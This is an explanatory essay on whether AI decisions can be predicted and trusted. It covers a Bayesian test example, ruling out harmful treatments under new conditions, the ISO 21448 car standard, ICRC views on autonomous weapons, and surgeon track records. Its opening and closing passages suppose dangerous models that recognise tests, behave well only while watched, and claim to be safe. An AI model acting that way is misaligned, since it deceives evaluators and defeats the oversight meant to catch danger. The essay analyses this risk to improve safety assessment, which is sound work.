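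$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{dangerous})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{dangerous})}$$

Suppose an inspector thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. A safe model would always pass a certain test, and a dangerous one would pass 5% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 95%. Now suppose half of all dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Dangerous models then pass 52.5% of the time, and a pass raises the chance that the model is safe to only 66%. If the inspector instead asks the model whether it is safe, both kinds will presumably say yes, and the chance stays at 50%.

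Nobody yet has a reliable way to inspect a general AI's goals. Behaviour alone is a poor guide, because an agent with the wrong map may walk away from the exit while trying to find it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behaviour with evidence from inside the model, and assesses an agent's actions against what it seems to believe.

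The pizza drone also shows that an inspector would have to check an AI's beliefs, which may be partly possible. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent does well enough at a small set of goals that people can check, then some of its picture of the world must be accurate. For example, a hospital robot that always gets from the pharmacy to the children's ward must be roughly right about the corridors between them. The method doesn't cover the rest of the agent's picture, so the robot could still be wrong about the roof.

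### Ruling out the dangerous decision

The engineer can give an assurance more easily if it covers less. Weak predictability, which means being able to rule out at least one decision, might be enough. But in Bellot and colleagues' medical example, the observer couldn't rule out either treatment once a second drug fixed every patient's blood pressure.

Suppose the two treatments are a pill and an injection. In the records, 40% of patients naturally had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. The pill worked for half of those patients, and the injection worked for all of them. Nobody knows how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about their responses, and the observer can't predict what it will do.

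| Treatment | Success rate if it fails for all of the other 60% | Success rate if it works for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Pill | 20% | 80% |
| Injection | 40% | 100% |

The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. The pill's best case of 80% is above the injection's worst case of 40%, and the injection's best case is above the pill's worst case, so the AI might choose either.

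In general, let $z$ be the new condition and let $P_d(z)$ be how often it occurred in the records under decision $d$. If the observer knows nothing else about the patient, decision $d^*$ is out when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z,\text{success}) \;>\; P_{d^*}(z,\text{success}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

The term $1 - P_{d^*}(z)$ is the share of cases that nobody has seen under the new condition. When it is large, the observer can rarely rule anything out.

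More information helps, but often not enough. Bellot and colleagues show that watching an AI in several environments can narrow the range of what it might believe. They also consider moving the medical AI to an older population, where 90% of patients have high blood pressure for reasons the observer doesn't fully understand. Even if both the AI and the observer know that figure, their method can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

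All of this assumes the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. The AI may instead have learned its own idea of health. If the observer knows that this idea nearly always counts a patient as healthy when the official measure does, they can still work out a range, though a somewhat wider one. If the observer doesn't know how the two are related, they can learn nothing from the records about what the AI will do in the new situation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that this is a real possibility, because training can leave it open which goal an agent has learned.

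To know that an AI will act safely, an observer needs to rule out the harmful decisions, however many others remain possible. Suppose an AI is choosing among ten treatments, one of which is lethal. An observer who has ruled out eight of the harmless ones has nearly predicted the choice, but the patient may still die. If the observer has instead ruled out only the lethal treatment, the AI could choose any of the other nine, so its choice is hard to predict even though the patient is safe.

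This method rules out only decisions that the AI would consider worse by its own standard of success. If the goal is for patients to recover, the method can exclude a lethal treatment, but not an action that achieves the goal very well while hurting somebody whose welfare isn't part of it. To rule that out, people need a limit that holds regardless of what the AI prefers, such as a pharmacy that doesn't stock the drug.

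The practical claim is therefore true of only some systems. It is true when people know a system only from watching it, put it in conditions unlike any they have seen it in, and leave it free to do something dangerous. Designers can often change at least one of these three things.

### Cars that meet the unexpected

Car makers already have to deal with situations that nobody listed in advance. An older standard covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers cars that do exactly what their makers built them to do and are still hazardous, for example because a camera can't cope with an unusual scene. It sorts the situations a car might meet into four areas, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains, according to whether they are safe and whether anyone knows about them. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".) With some invented examples, the areas look like this:

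| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dry motorway in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | A circus parade that the car would handle well, though nobody has tested it | A new road sign that the car will mistake for a lorry |

The standard doesn't treat unknown situations as unsafe. It aims to shrink both the known and the unknown unsafe areas. Engineers search for unknown hazards, then deal with the known ones by improving the car or restricting where it can drive.

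Engineers can never prove that they have found every hazard, so ISO 21448 requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk. It defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and what counts as unreasonable depends on society's moral views. Engineers might use traffic statistics to choose an acceptable accident rate, then set a testing target. If the acceptable rate were one accident per million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without an accident before its makers could be 95% sure of meeting it. They could run this test without predicting what any of the cars would do on a particular corner.

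This approach works best when the test roads resemble those where the car will be used. Accident statistics are also a much poorer guide to risk when someone is trying to cause an accident, and ISO covers deliberate attacks on a car's software in a different standard.

### Weapons that choose their targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) called on governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it described as ones whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone has activated it.

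The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that all such weapons are unpredictable to some degree. But it doesn't propose to ban them all. Some warships, for example, carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. The crew can't say which missile will trigger the gun, but they can be fairly sure that a fishing boat won't.

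According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must first make sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. She doesn't have to predict which of those strikes will happen. ICRC thinks a commander can rule out unlawful strikes only under strict limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and recommends using such weapons only where no civilians are present.

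Landmines show that people can understand how a weapon works without being able to predict whom it will harm. The ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons, and what sets one off is well understood. But the soldier who buries it can't know whether a soldier or a child will step on it years later. A 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them, which limits the damage without anyone having to predict it. In 1997 most governments decided that restrictions weren't enough for mines designed to be triggered by people, and banned them.

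ICRC is stricter than the car standard about probabilities. It doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a weapon swarm well enough to use it lawfully when people can predict the swarm's performance only as a range of likely results. One reason for the difference is that the law of war requires a human judgement about each attack, so good average performance doesn't excuse an unlawful strike. Another is that enemies will try to deceive or hack a weapon, which makes its past performance less informative.

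Some people argue that autonomous weapons would obey the law better than soldiers do. The ICRC replies that people, not weapons, have to obey the law, and that the right comparison is between a commander who chooses a target and one who uses a weapon that will choose the target for her.

The ICRC is less convincing when it infers unpredictable effects from an opaque mechanism. It considers weapons that use machine learning likely candidates for the ban because people can't explain how they work. But if an opaque system can fire only at objects approaching a ship at twice the speed of sound, its effects may be much easier to predict than a landmine's. The ICRC could reply that a reviewer who can't explain a system won't know how it will behave when conditions change. That worry is reasonable for a system that recognises its own targets, and even more so for one that keeps learning after activation.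 It is weaker when a separate, simpler device limits what the system can shoot at.

### Why people trust a surgeon

People often rely on experts whose decisions they can't foresee. A patient doesn't know where the surgeon will make the next cut, and couldn't judge it if she did. How much to trust an unpredictable expert depends on the expert's track record, how bad mistakes would be, and whether they can be undone. The same considerations apply to AI.

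Suppose an AI recommends a strange new layout for a warehouse. The layout has a 90% chance of saving £1,000 and a 10% chance of causing £20,000 of damage before anyone can change it. On average, the owner would lose £1,100 by trying it. If a supervisor could spot the problem on the first morning and put everything back for £500, the owner would gain £850 on average. The layout is equally surprising in both cases, and the owner is equally unsure whether it will work.

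Whether unforeseeable behaviour is unsafe also depends on the stakes. If 1% of an AI's decisions are terrible, its users will waste a few evenings if it recommends films, but people will drown if it decides when to open a dam. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it isn't enough to show that a general AI is plausibly safe. That standard is sensible for an AI that might end human life, but would be odd for one that recommends films.

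A track record can replace understanding to some extent. If a surgeon has performed 3,000 similar operations without a death, a patient can be about 95% sure that the risk is below one in 1,000, even without knowing anything about surgery. But 3,000 successful appendix removals are very little evidence of how well the surgeon would remove a brain tumour.

Track records are harder to rely on for AI than for surgeons. A surgeon is much the same person from one month to the next, while a company can replace a model overnight with a new version that has no record. Patients also know a good deal about what surgeons want, because surgeons are people who have colleagues and could lose their licences. And while a surgeon's blind spot endangers only her own patients, a blind spot in a model used by 10,000 hospitals endangers patients in all of them, possibly before anyone notices the pattern.

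A second opinion from another copy of the model may not help. The engineering firm itemis makes this point about cars, where a second camera of the same type duplicates the weakness of the first. A different kind of sensor is more useful. Similarly, a doctor who didn't learn medicine from the model can give a more useful second opinion than another copy can.

Track records are least useful where the stakes are highest. A hospital can learn from 3,000 appendix operations because it can survive the ones that go wrong. Nobody can build a similar record for giving an AI control of a country's nuclear weapons, because a single failure could be catastrophic. People would have to rely on the AI's record in exercises and smaller jobs, and it might be able to distinguish these from real control and behave differently.
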